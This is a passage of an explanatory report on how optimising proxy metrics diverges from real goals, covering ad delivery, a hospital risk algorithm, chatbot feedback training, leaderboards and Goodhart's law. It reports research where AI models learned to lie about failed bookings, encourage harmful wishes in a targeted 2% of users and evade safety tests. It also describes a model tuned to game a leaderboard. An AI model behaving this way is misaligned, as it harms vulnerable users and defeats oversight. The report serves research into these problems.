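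In the clicks campaign, men received 55.0% of impressions with a known gender (99% confidence interval 54.8% to 55.4%), and the skew towards men was consistent over the 31 weeks. In the conversions campaign, the skew changed direction from week to week, and men's overall share was 48.6% (48.0% to 49.1%). Corpus and Koenecke count delivery as balanced if the interval includes 50%, so by their rule the second campaign leaned slightly towards women overall. That interval may be too narrow, because its formula treats impressions as independent and the weekly swings suggest that they were not.

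Corpus and Koenecke suggest that base rates explain the difference. In the clicks campaign, men clicked on the advert more often than women, so a system that maximises clicks gains by showing it to more men. In the conversions campaign, women had slightly more conversions per impression, so maximising conversions would favour showing the advert to women. Corpus and Koenecke present this as a hypothesis because they cannot see how Google sets its bids.

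There are further reasons for caution. The click rates come only from people Google had already selected, so they may not match the rates in the whole target audience. The campaigns used the same keywords over the same months, so they may have competed for the same searches. If they did, a man who saw one campaign's advert was unavailable to the other. Prices may also have contributed, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a higher price for women should have pushed both campaigns towards men.

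If the hypothesis is right, conversions were the better proxy for this agency only because women happened to convert about as often as men. Another advert could have the opposite pattern. Neither metric measures the balance the agency wanted, so the agency could not rely on either to produce it.

### Splitting the budget

An advertiser can restore some control with a *budget split*, which replaces one campaign with several, each with its own budget and target group. The simplest split by gender has one campaign for men and one for women. On Google, this would exclude everyone whose gender the company has not inferred, because advertisers cannot target the unknown group by itself. Corpus and Koenecke wanted to include these people, partly because earlier research suggests they are more likely to be poor or non-binary.

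Their solution used four campaigns: men, women, men plus users of unknown gender, and women plus users of unknown gender. To avoid bidding against itself, the agency alternated between two pairs. The women's campaign ran alongside men plus unknown, and the men's campaign ran alongside women plus unknown. The agency split the budget equally between men and women. It used this design for both goals for six weeks in early 2025. The table gives the men's share among users with a known gender, with 99% confidence intervals for impressions.

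| Targeting | Clicks goal: spending | Clicks goal: impressions | Conversions goal: impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (original) | 56.3% | 55.0% (54.8–55.4) | 48.6% (48.0–49.1) |
| One gender plus unknown | 53.2% | 54.7% (53.3–56.1) | 49.4% (47.8–51.1) |
| One gender only | 49.9% | 52.2% (51.0–53.4) | 52.6% (50.8–54.3) |

Including unknown users barely changed the skew with the clicks goal. The new interval contains the original 55.0% and excludes 50%, so the evidence that the audience became more balanced is weak. Corpus and Koenecke estimate that, at the scale of the original campaign, the change would show the adverts to about 400 more women. Targeting one gender at a time worked better with the clicks goal and would have reached over 4,000 more women. With the conversions goal, it overcorrected, turning a slight skew towards women into a larger one towards men.

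Equal spending did not produce equal impressions because the prices differed. In the single-gender clicks campaigns, men accounted for 49.9% of spending and 52.2% of impressions, so showing an ad to a woman cost about 10% more than showing it to a man. The agency would have needed to spend about 52.3% of the money on women to equalise impressions, assuming prices stayed the same. In the original clicks campaign, by the same calculation, an impression cost about 5% less for women than for men, probably because women clicked less often and Google charges by the click. Prices from the original campaign would therefore have been a poor guide to how to split the budget, and Corpus and Koenecke advise advertisers to keep adjusting budgets as results come in.

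Narrower targeting also raised the overall cost per 1,000 impressions. Single-gender campaigns were the most expensive, and those that included unknown users cost less than these but more than the original. With a fixed budget, the agency had to choose between a more balanced audience and a larger one. The new campaigns also ran at a different time from the original and began with a learning period in which results are unstable, so seasonal changes or the restart could explain part of the difference in cost or delivery.

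### Meta's correction inside the auction

Platforms do not let US advertisers for housing, jobs and credit target people by gender or race. These advertisers therefore cannot split their budgets between such groups, and Meta has to make the correction itself. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta agreed to build the *Variance Reduction System* (VRS) for housing adverts, and it later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts.

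The VRS compares two shares for each group. One is the group's share of the advert's impressions. The other is its "eligible" share, which is its share of all advert impressions that people in the target audience received on Meta in the previous 30 days. The system calculates

variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|.

If the eligible audience is 50% men and 50% women, and 40% of the advert's impressions go to men and 60% to women, the variance is 10%. The VRS then raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for particular viewers to reduce the variance. The predicted action rate stays in the auction formula, but the adjusted bid offsets its effect on who sees the advert.

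In their 2025 evaluation, Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical adverts on separate, similar audiences and labelled one advert in each pair as housing, which turns the VRS on. In all 18 relevant pairs, variance by race was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it. The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of the VRS, because Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's eligible shares and estimated them from the average delivery of the adverts with the VRS on. This makes those adverts look closer to the target.

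The correction reduced the number of people reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.0%. Some of the gain in balance came from *levelling down*, showing an advert to fewer people in the favoured group without reaching more in the other. Both groups saw less of a hair-product advert, which Facebook would otherwise have shown mainly to Black women, in four of six comparisons by race or gender. Black users made up 43–44% of the audience when the advert carried a housing label, 55–60% with a job or credit label, and 60–65% with no label. The settlement sets binding thresholds only for housing.

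Imana and colleagues also tried splitting the budget, with $5 for each combination of two races and two genders. In the vast majority of comparisons, the split reached more people in every group than a single $20 campaign under the VRS. Corpus and Koenecke found that splits are expensive, but they compared them with uncorrected campaigns, so the two results are compatible. Meta could run such splits for advertisers who may not target by race or gender themselves, using the race estimates it already makes for the VRS.

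The settlement's measure is also a proxy. The settlement aims for fair access to housing adverts, but the measure counts impressions instead of people. If men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, an advert shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman scores as perfectly balanced. The measure also counts large and small adverts equally. Of the housing adverts with at least 1,000 impressions, 81% must have a variance by race below 10%, and the rest are exempt. Using data on political adverts, Imana and colleagues calculated that exempting the largest 19% would leave out 79% of all impressions. They describe this as a gap in the rules and do not accuse Meta of exploiting it.

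### When the measured outcome selects the wrong people

In these audits, the metric did not include balance between groups. A metric can also be a poor measure of the quality its owner wants to find. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied software that helps US hospitals choose patients for extra care, such as attention from dedicated nurses. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

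Obermeyer and colleagues studied 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at one large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

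The cause was unequal access to care, which meant that the health system spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs. Black patients in the sample cost more on average, $8,442 a year compared with $7,540 for White patients, so cost reflected some of their greater need. But they also had more active chronic illnesses, an average of 1.90 compared with 1.20. Dividing average cost by average number of illnesses gives about $4,400 per illness for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients, though this comparison is rough because some illnesses cost more to treat than others. Black patients also had more emergency visits and fewer outpatient visits, which is consistent with unequal access.

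According to Obermeyer and colleagues, the Black share of patients who receive extra help would rise from 17.7% to 46.5% if Black and White patients with the same score were equally sick. The 46.5% figure is not a measured result of retraining the software to predict something other than cost.

The software used patients' past bills to decide who should get more care, but patients who had trouble getting care had lower bills. A developer could easily miss this problem, since cost looked like an effective proxy for health by some measures of predictive accuracy. Even an accurate measure of need would be a proxy, because the programme's real aim is closer to *uplift*, the change in a person's outcome that the help causes, and hospitals only assume that the sickest patients benefit most.

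Advertising can select the wrong people more directly, because someone who has fallen for a scam advert has also clicked on an advert. In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal Meta documents in an article that the Pulitzer Prizes reproduce on their page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to the documents, people who click on scam adverts are likely to see more of them, because Meta's personalisation system tries to match adverts to people's interests. In one document from December 2024, Meta estimated that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day. The article gives no figure for how many more scam adverts people see after clicking on one.

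We would expect this from the auction formula, since a click raises the person's estimated action rate for similar adverts. Click records do not show whether the person was satisfied or defrauded, so the people most vulnerable to fraud can look like the most promising audience for fraudulent adverts.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams." He also said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% worldwide over 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advert content so far in 2025. Both figures concern the total volume of scams, which could fall while the remaining adverts still went mostly to people who click, so they don't settle the narrower claim about those people.

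One of Meta's countermeasures may even concentrate scams on these people. According to the documents, Meta bans an advertiser only when its software is at least 95% certain of fraud, and makes other suspected scammers pay more to win auctions. Suppose a scammer bids $1 per click, and one person has a 5% chance of clicking while another has a 1% chance. Ignoring quality scores, the bids are worth $50 and $10 per 1,000 impressions. If the best rival advert is worth $8, the scam reaches both people. If a penalty halves the value of the scammer's bids to $25 and $5, the scam reaches only the person more likely to click. Stone said the penalties were meant to reduce scam advertising overall, and that tests after their introduction found fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

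## How does the audience decide what the system says?

The people a system reaches also supply its feedback, so they influence what it says next. A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings learns what its raters reward, just as Alibaba's title generator learned what its shoppers clicked on. If the system can distinguish between kinds of people, it can learn to talk to each kind differently.

A system that can tell users apart can treat even a very small group differently. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users give a thumbs-up only when it endorses a harmful plan, and the other 98% only when it gives honest advice. The chatbot gets 98% approval if it gives everyone honest advice, but 100% if it recognises the 2% and endorses only their plans. The same applies to a group of 0.2%, although the system has fewer examples to learn from when a group is rarer.

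A chatbot can gain approval by endorsing some users' plans even if it can't perfectly identify which users reward endorsement. Suppose 200 of 10,000 users reward it, and 90% of them show a cue, such as asking the chatbot to make every decision, compared with 1% of the rest. The cue then picks out 180 people who want endorsement and 98 who want honest advice. Endorsing the plans of everyone who shows the cue raises overall approval but gives those 98 people harmful encouragement. If 5% of the rest showed the cue, the 180 would be outnumbered by 490, and honest advice would earn more approval.

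### Training on simulated thumbs-up ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training finds such groups. The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model already trained to avoid harmful replies. Simulated users talked to it and rated the conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising. They used *Kahneman–Tversky optimisation* (KTO), which learns from single replies marked good or bad and does not need the pairs of replies that DPO uses.

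Llama-3-8B-Instruct also supplied the simulated users' ratings, except in the advice setting, where GPT-4o-mini did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations across four settings.

| Setting | What tended to earn a thumbs-up | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish, sometimes with practical tips |
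| Booking | News that a booking had worked, although the booking tool had failed | Claim success, cast doubt on the trip, or carry on as if nothing had gone wrong |
| Advice | A pleasant experience after a risky choice, such as trying smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took the risk |
| Politics | Agreement with the user's opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before this training, the model mostly behaved well, though it already gave some bad advice and tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. KTO had no special way of searching for it and relied on replies the model produced by chance.

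The settings differ in how plausible their users are. Users in the booking setting can't see the failed tool call, so any of them might reward the lie. The advice setting assumes that users who make the harmful choice enjoy it, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. In the therapy-talk setting, many real users would presumably prefer a difficult truth to encouragement, so Williams and colleagues used it to test a mixed audience.

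### Singling out 2% of users

For the mixed audience, Claude wrote some characters who were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and others who made their own decisions. Only the first kind rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the trained model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else. Its replies differed in this way even when two conversations had openings that were identical except for the character's traits.

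The model's input included these character descriptions, so susceptible users were easier to recognise than they might be in an ordinary chat. But the effect remained when the descriptions did not say that these users were gullible. The model needed only a visible difference between users that correlated with their ratings. A deployed chatbot could find one in a user's earlier messages or in its stored memory of that user. It has less opportunity to do this with paid raters, because it usually has no information about the person who will score its reply.

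Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first mixed conversations from two public safety datasets into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour fell only slightly. This makes sense if the safety data rarely contains the cue, since the model can then learn to behave safely in general but harmfully towards users who show the cue.

The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. Williams and colleagues tried a general instruction, a list of principles, and a five-point harm scale that rejected any conversation scoring above 2. They also used the rejected replies as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead steered users away from booking, for example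 by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge had become a second audience, and this reply satisfied both it and the user. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed.

Standard safety tests gave little warning. Training often left scores for *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity unchanged, even when every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. When 2% of simulated users in therapy conversations did so, the scores matched the original model's. General test questions do not contain the cue that triggers the behaviour. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not fix the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. The model's written reasoning was also an unreliable warning, because it almost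 always justified the harmful reply as good for the user.

Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, including the one with 27 billion parameters, so the effect was not limited to one small model. The experiments are good evidence of what this training does when a few users reward harm, but no real people took part, so the results cannot show how many real users reward harm or how easily a model could recognise them.

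### What real users reward

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines user feedback on conversations with Anthropic's Claude that had "disempowerment potential", meaning they could leave people less in control of their own beliefs or choices in ways they would regret. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received thumbs-up ratings more often than the baseline. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes chose the reply with greater disempowerment potential.

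Some real feedback therefore points in the same direction as the feedback that Williams and colleagues simulated. The Claude data does not show what a model trained on it would do, or whether that model would single anyone out. The ratings also came only from people who chose to press the button, and *Who's in Charge?* notes that some users may simply want to defer to the chatbot. The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is closer to a test in deployment.

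Vulnerable people may also favour a warm, relational style of conversation. *I am here for you* (2025), a study of 284 adolescents, found that a chatbot with this style appealed especially to those who were socially and emotionally vulnerable. Younger participants trusted it slightly more (r = −0.15 between age and trust). A developer who optimised for these adolescents' approval could give the most relational chatbot to the people most likely to depend on it, though the study measured preferences and not later harm.

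Differences between ordinary groups of users are less clear. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) compared people's rankings of language models by age, ethnicity and politics. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. But *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which asked people to judge marketing ideas, found only small differences in rank between age groups from 25 to 64. Ranks shifted more among younger and older people, but this could be chance, because each of those groups gave fewer than 200 ratings. The two studies may disagree because they used different tasks. Ranks can also exaggerate small differences when several models have similar scores.

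### Voters on a public leaderboard

AI developers also compete for the approval of volunteers on the website Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena). Anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which uses the same S-shaped relationship as AdLlama's reward model. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them, ignoring ties.

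In April 2025, an "experimental" version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the LMArena leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). It released more than 2,000 of the votes, with the prompts and answers. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental model consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons.

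The public version lacked this expressive style, and Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick* reports that it ranked below months-old rivals. A Meta executive denied accusations that the company had manipulated Llama 4 to raise its benchmark scores. The two ranks suggest that tuning a model for voters can raise its position considerably. They don't show whether Meta's ordinary users would have liked the experimental version, since only leaderboard users voted on it.

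Developers could also test many versions of a model anonymously before release and publish only the one with the best score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) used data on two million votes and found 27 private Meta models on the main leaderboard shortly before the Llama 4 launch. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

Publishing only the best of several scores rewards luck as well as quality. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlap, but that overlap is also why publishing only the higher score would overstate the model's quality. With 27 identical copies and similar margins, the highest score would be about 20 points above the model's true level on average.

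Arena estimates this error at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and new votes after release gradually remove it. Singh and colleagues simulated larger gains, but their figures are not a reliable measure of the real size. They report about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another, and Arena notes that the result depends on how much variation the simulation assumes.

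If Arena's voters prefer one version's answers, that version will keep winning as new votes come in. Arena argues that it is good to help developers identify their best models, which is fair if its voters want what the eventual customers want. But Singh and colleagues say the site's users lean towards software developers. One sample of 33,000 prompts contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The audience also changes. English fell from over 80% of prompts in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025.

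Data from the site can help a model suit this audience. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of data. With no Arena data, the model won 23.5% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site. With 30% Arena data it won 42.7%, and with 70% it won 49.9%. The gain did not extend to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, where the three models scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively. Arena objects that a language model, not human voters, judged the ArenaHard answers. MMLU is also a weak test of whether other people would like the new answers, because it measures knowledge and not style.

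Arena has since changed its rules. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), if the site had tested more than ten versions of a model at once, the score was provisional until the released model received 2,000 new votes. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a score is preliminary if the model was tested anonymously before release, regardless of how many versions were tested. Arena also addresses the Maverick problem by requiring a developer that releases a model early on Arena to confirm in writing that the public will get an identical model, and by removing the model if it differs.

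Arena still lets developers test several versions privately and sends the results only to them. Willison objected in 2025 that hiding scores encourages developers to game the system and deprives the public of useful information about their progress.

Arena has also begun to measure more than votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in June 2026 it launched a ranking for AI agents that uses signals such as file downloads, retries and users' disapproval. One signal, "steerability", initially measured whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. A model that made no mistakes earned no credit, so in September Arena changed the calculation to reward getting a task right the first time. In October it added an index of failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task.

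### AI agents as buyers

A seller's audience can also be software that shops for someone else. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and asked three AI models to choose a product for "a typical person". Each model saw a screenshot of eight listings in two rows. The researchers randomly changed the listings' positions, prices, ratings and tags to measure how each one affected the choice. The table shows their estimates for a product that a model would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

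| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Add an "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Raise the rating by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude the two middle columns, and Gemini the third and fourth. A seller therefore has no single best position to buy. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and position still mattered when they received a plain text list instead of a screenshot. The audience can also change between versions of a model. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, while the official release favoured the top.

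Allouah and colleagues then let an AI seller adapt to these buyers. The seller received data on how often the buyer model chose each product, then rewrote one product's description, with instructions not to invent features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. The change was not statistically significant in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and product category, and the gain in the other six ranged from 9 to 23.6 points.

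The researchers did not test the rewritten descriptions on people, so it is unclear whether a rewrite made a product easier for anyone to understand or used wording that appeals only to one model. The shop was also simpler than a real one, with no separate product pages, and only one seller adapted at a time. Newer models made fewer outright mistakes in the paper's simpler tests, so these figures may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026.

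Website owners face a similar problem when they want an AI search engine to cite their pages. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reviews 45 studies, many of them about how to achieve this, which is known as *generative engine optimisation*. The best-known result, a gain of "up to 40%", came from adding quotations to a page. This raised the page's share of the answer, weighted by position, from 19.3% to 27.2%. However, the experiment gave the model the page as one of five sources, so it did not test whether a search engine would find the page.

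Later tests were less encouraging. In one benchmark, only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject area produced a significant improvement, and gains shrank as more competitors adopted the same method. In an online shopping test, ten of fifteen common techniques had no benefit or did harm, although rewriting instructions that had been systematically optimised worked better.

An AI search engine contains more than one audience, because a retrieval system first selects pages and a language model then writes an answer from them. Martinez describes a test of both stages with 171,003 documents, in which rewriting the main text of pages reduced their appearances among the top 20 results by about 9% and their citations in the final answer by 6%. A rewrite can therefore suit the model that writes the answer but make the page less likely to reach it.

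A citation does not necessarily lead to a sale. Martinez found no technique that consistently affected, across platforms, whether search engines find a page or what people do afterwards. On one website, visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold after the owner optimised some pages, but visits to the untreated pages also rose 3.5-fold as ChatGPT grew. A controlled analysis attributed a further 1.8-fold increase to the changes, but a placebo test did not rule out chance (p = 0.16). Sellers can also manipulate these systems. In one experiment, text designed to influence the model raised the rate at which it recommended a fictitious camera from 34% to 59.4%.

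### Customers played by language models

Developers who cannot wait for real buyers may use a *simulated audience*, in which language models play customers, voters or users and their reactions serve as feedback. Simulated customers are cheap and always available, but they may want different things from the people they represent. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) compared language models with people doing shopping tasks with Amazon's assistant, Rufus. The simulated shoppers praised the assistant more uniformly than people did, and their comments had less variety and nuance. An agent and a human participant chose exactly the same product in only 1.3% of cases, but that figure alone is weaker evidence of a problem, because two people might also rarely choose the same product from a huge catalogue.

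In *Sell More, Play Less*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) show that the choice of simulated customer can change which sales agent scores best. They tested 15 language models as salespeople in 1,805 scenarios covering financial services and consumer goods. GPT-4o played the customer in one set of conversations. In the other, the customer was CustomerLM, a smaller model they had trained on more than 8,000 sales conversations involving crowdworkers. Each salesperson's score combined the customer's intention to buy at the end with a rating of how well the conversation had progressed towards a sale.

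The models' scores with GPT-4o as the customer and with CustomerLM correlated at only 0.24 in English and 0.57 in Chinese. In English, Doubao-1.5-pro came second with GPT-4o and eleventh with CustomerLM. In Chinese, the small model GLM-4-9B came eighth with GPT-4o and first with CustomerLM. Gemini-3-pro had the top English score with both customers, although it tied for first when CustomerLM was the customer.

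With only 15 models, these correlations are imprecise. An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.31 to 0.67 for English and from 0.08 to 0.84 for Chinese, so the difference between the languages could be due to chance. The English scores with each customer also fell within one point of each other and came from a single run, so their order is sensitive to noise. Still, a developer who used one simulator to choose a sales agent would have little assurance that the same agent would score best with the other.

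CustomerLM appears to be a more realistic customer than GPT-4o. When asked to continue real sales conversations, it slipped into the salesperson's role in 8.8% of its turns, compared with 17.4% for GPT-4o. Human ratings of the simulated conversations agreed closely with the automatic scores (r = 0.86 on average). Because the raters read the same simulated conversations, this agreement supports the scoring method but doesn't show that the customers are realistic. Su and colleagues did not compare either simulated customer's decisions with actual sales.

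The two customers, CustomerLM and GPT-4o, also respond differently to pressure. Su and colleagues let salespeople try again after a customer had declined. In one English conversation, CustomerLM politely asked for time to think. Doubao responded by offering a limited-time discount, mentioning other buyers and warning of scarcity, and CustomerLM then refused outright. GPT-4o tends to stay polite under such pressure, so a sales agent trained only on its reactions could learn to keep pushing without ever encountering a customer who was driven away.

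## Why does optimising a proxy pull it away from the objective?

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail once it becomes a target: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

*Regressional* divergence comes from noise. A shop that tests fifty headlines and keeps the one with the most sales will probably pick a good headline that also had a lucky week, so its later sales will be lower.

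*Extremal* divergence happens when the search reaches options unlike those anyone checked the metric on. Suppose, among product descriptions of 50 to 150 words, longer ones sell better. A text generator that extends this trend may write 900 words that nobody finishes. Sometimes people's behaviour changes abruptly instead. A 20% discount brings in more customers, but a 90% discount may bring in resellers or make people suspect a scam.

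*Causal* divergence happens when someone raises the metric in a way that doesn't advance the objective. Keen customers watch product videos and also buy more, so video views predict sales. If a shop makes its videos play automatically, views go up but sales may not. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a similar case in a working AI system. An automated judge accepted 80.0% of the system's explanations, up from 23.1%, because a revised prompt copied the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system was no more precise at identifying defects.

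*Adversarial* divergence involves other people with their own goals. A firm that pays partners for each customer enquiry may receive enquiries that the partners typed in themselves. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed the snakes.

### How much noise costs

Regressional divergence is the easiest to calculate. Suppose each advert has a true value V, and the shop sees only a proxy score M = V + e, where e is random error. V and e are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Half the variation in M then comes from V, so an advert with score m has an expected true value of m/2. The table shows the results when the shop picks the highest-scoring advert from n adverts.

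| Adverts tested | Winner's average proxy score | Winner's average true value | Average true value if the shop could see V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The gap between score and true value widens with every row, but the true value keeps rising. Choosing by the proxy M always captures 71% of the gain from choosing by V, because the correlation between M and V is 0.71 and, with normal distributions, this share equals the correlation.

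Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for independent normal value and error:

E[V | M = m] = E[V] + (m − E[V] − E[e]) × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(e)).

The final fraction can be small but is never negative, so with this kind of noise, a higher score never implies a lower expected value.

According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), regressional divergence seems the easiest kind to correct, because Bayes' rule shows how far to discount a high score. But in the example above, the discount is one half for every advert, so it corrects the forecast without changing the winner. It changes the choice only when some scores are noisier than others, as when one headline has had 200 views and another 20,000. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* suggests that the leftover error may be irrelevant to the point of Goodhart's law, since nothing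 unexpected goes wrong. Even so, a firm that sets its budget for a score of 3.55 and gets a value of 1.77 has overspent.

### Overoptimisation curves

In experiments with language models, true quality often does fall. To measure this effect without paying for huge numbers of human judgements, Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of texts, and they used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n* sampling, which generates n texts and keeps the one with the highest score. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell.

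They measured optimisation pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. For best-of-n, the divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. The gold score followed two formulas:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d).

Here α sets the early gains and β sets how quickly they erode. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it peaks at 1.00 with about 150 candidates and drops to 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still held in experiments up to n = 60,000.

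Noise alone could not explain the fall in gold scores, so "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes it mainly to extremal divergence, as the optimised texts became less like the proxy's training data. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. The gold model was a stand-in for human judges, so the experiment does not cover cases where those judges reward the wrong thing.

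Later work has confirmed the basic pattern. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) calls the rise and fall a common trend in best-of-n sampling. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) extends part of it to models that control robots, where increasing n makes the system more likely to choose actions with overestimated scores.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They prove that, in a simplified model, the gain in true value cannot exceed

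σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

In this formula, σ is the spread of true values, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is now the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the fraction of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The reasoning is similar to the best-of-n calculation. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of N normal draws exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 log N). Once K passes roughly log(pM), the data cannot support more gains, and further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

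Because of the logarithm, adding data raises the data limit slowly. If p is 0.5, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 25%. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, the square-root-logarithmic form explained 97–99% of the variation. The theory assumes that true values are independent and normally distributed, so it is a better guide to the effect of limited data than to the damage from a specific flaw in the metric.

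A proxy's accuracy on a fixed test set may not predict how well it works as a training signal. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge pairs of stories. Judges that wrote out their reasoning were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories than judges that gave only a verdict. But when the judges were used to train a story-writing model, the verdict-only judges produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons.

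In one run with a reasoning judge, the writing model's rating from a separate reference judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the model at its peak would beat the final version about 85% of the time. Raychev and colleagues caution that the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and that a limited follow-up with another reference judge was inconclusive. Still, a firm that picks a metric by its accuracy on last year's adverts relies on the same kind of test.

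### Objectives that compete for the same resources

Quality can also fall because the metric omits something the owner values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety of content and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of these four quantities. Because attention and screen space are limited, the sum of the four quantities' squares cannot exceed 100. The designers give the system a metric that covers only revenue and engagement quality.

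Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and variety and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system raises the two measured qualities equally, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5, then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement quality reach 7.07 each and the other two reach zero. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1, but the owner ends up worse off than at the start. In a sales conversation, the limited resource might be time, since minutes spent pressing for a decision can't be spent checking that the product suits the customer.

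Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a fixed proxy of this kind eventually pushes utility below any level you choose, under certain conditions:

- The owner values every attribute, and the proxy increases with each attribute it includes but omits at least one.
- All the attributes draw on a shared constraint, so beyond some point one can increase only if another decreases.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than the chosen level. (Formally, the set of feasible states with at least that much utility must be compact.) Diminishing returns to each attribute are one way to satisfy this.
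- An omitted attribute can fall low enough to do the damage.

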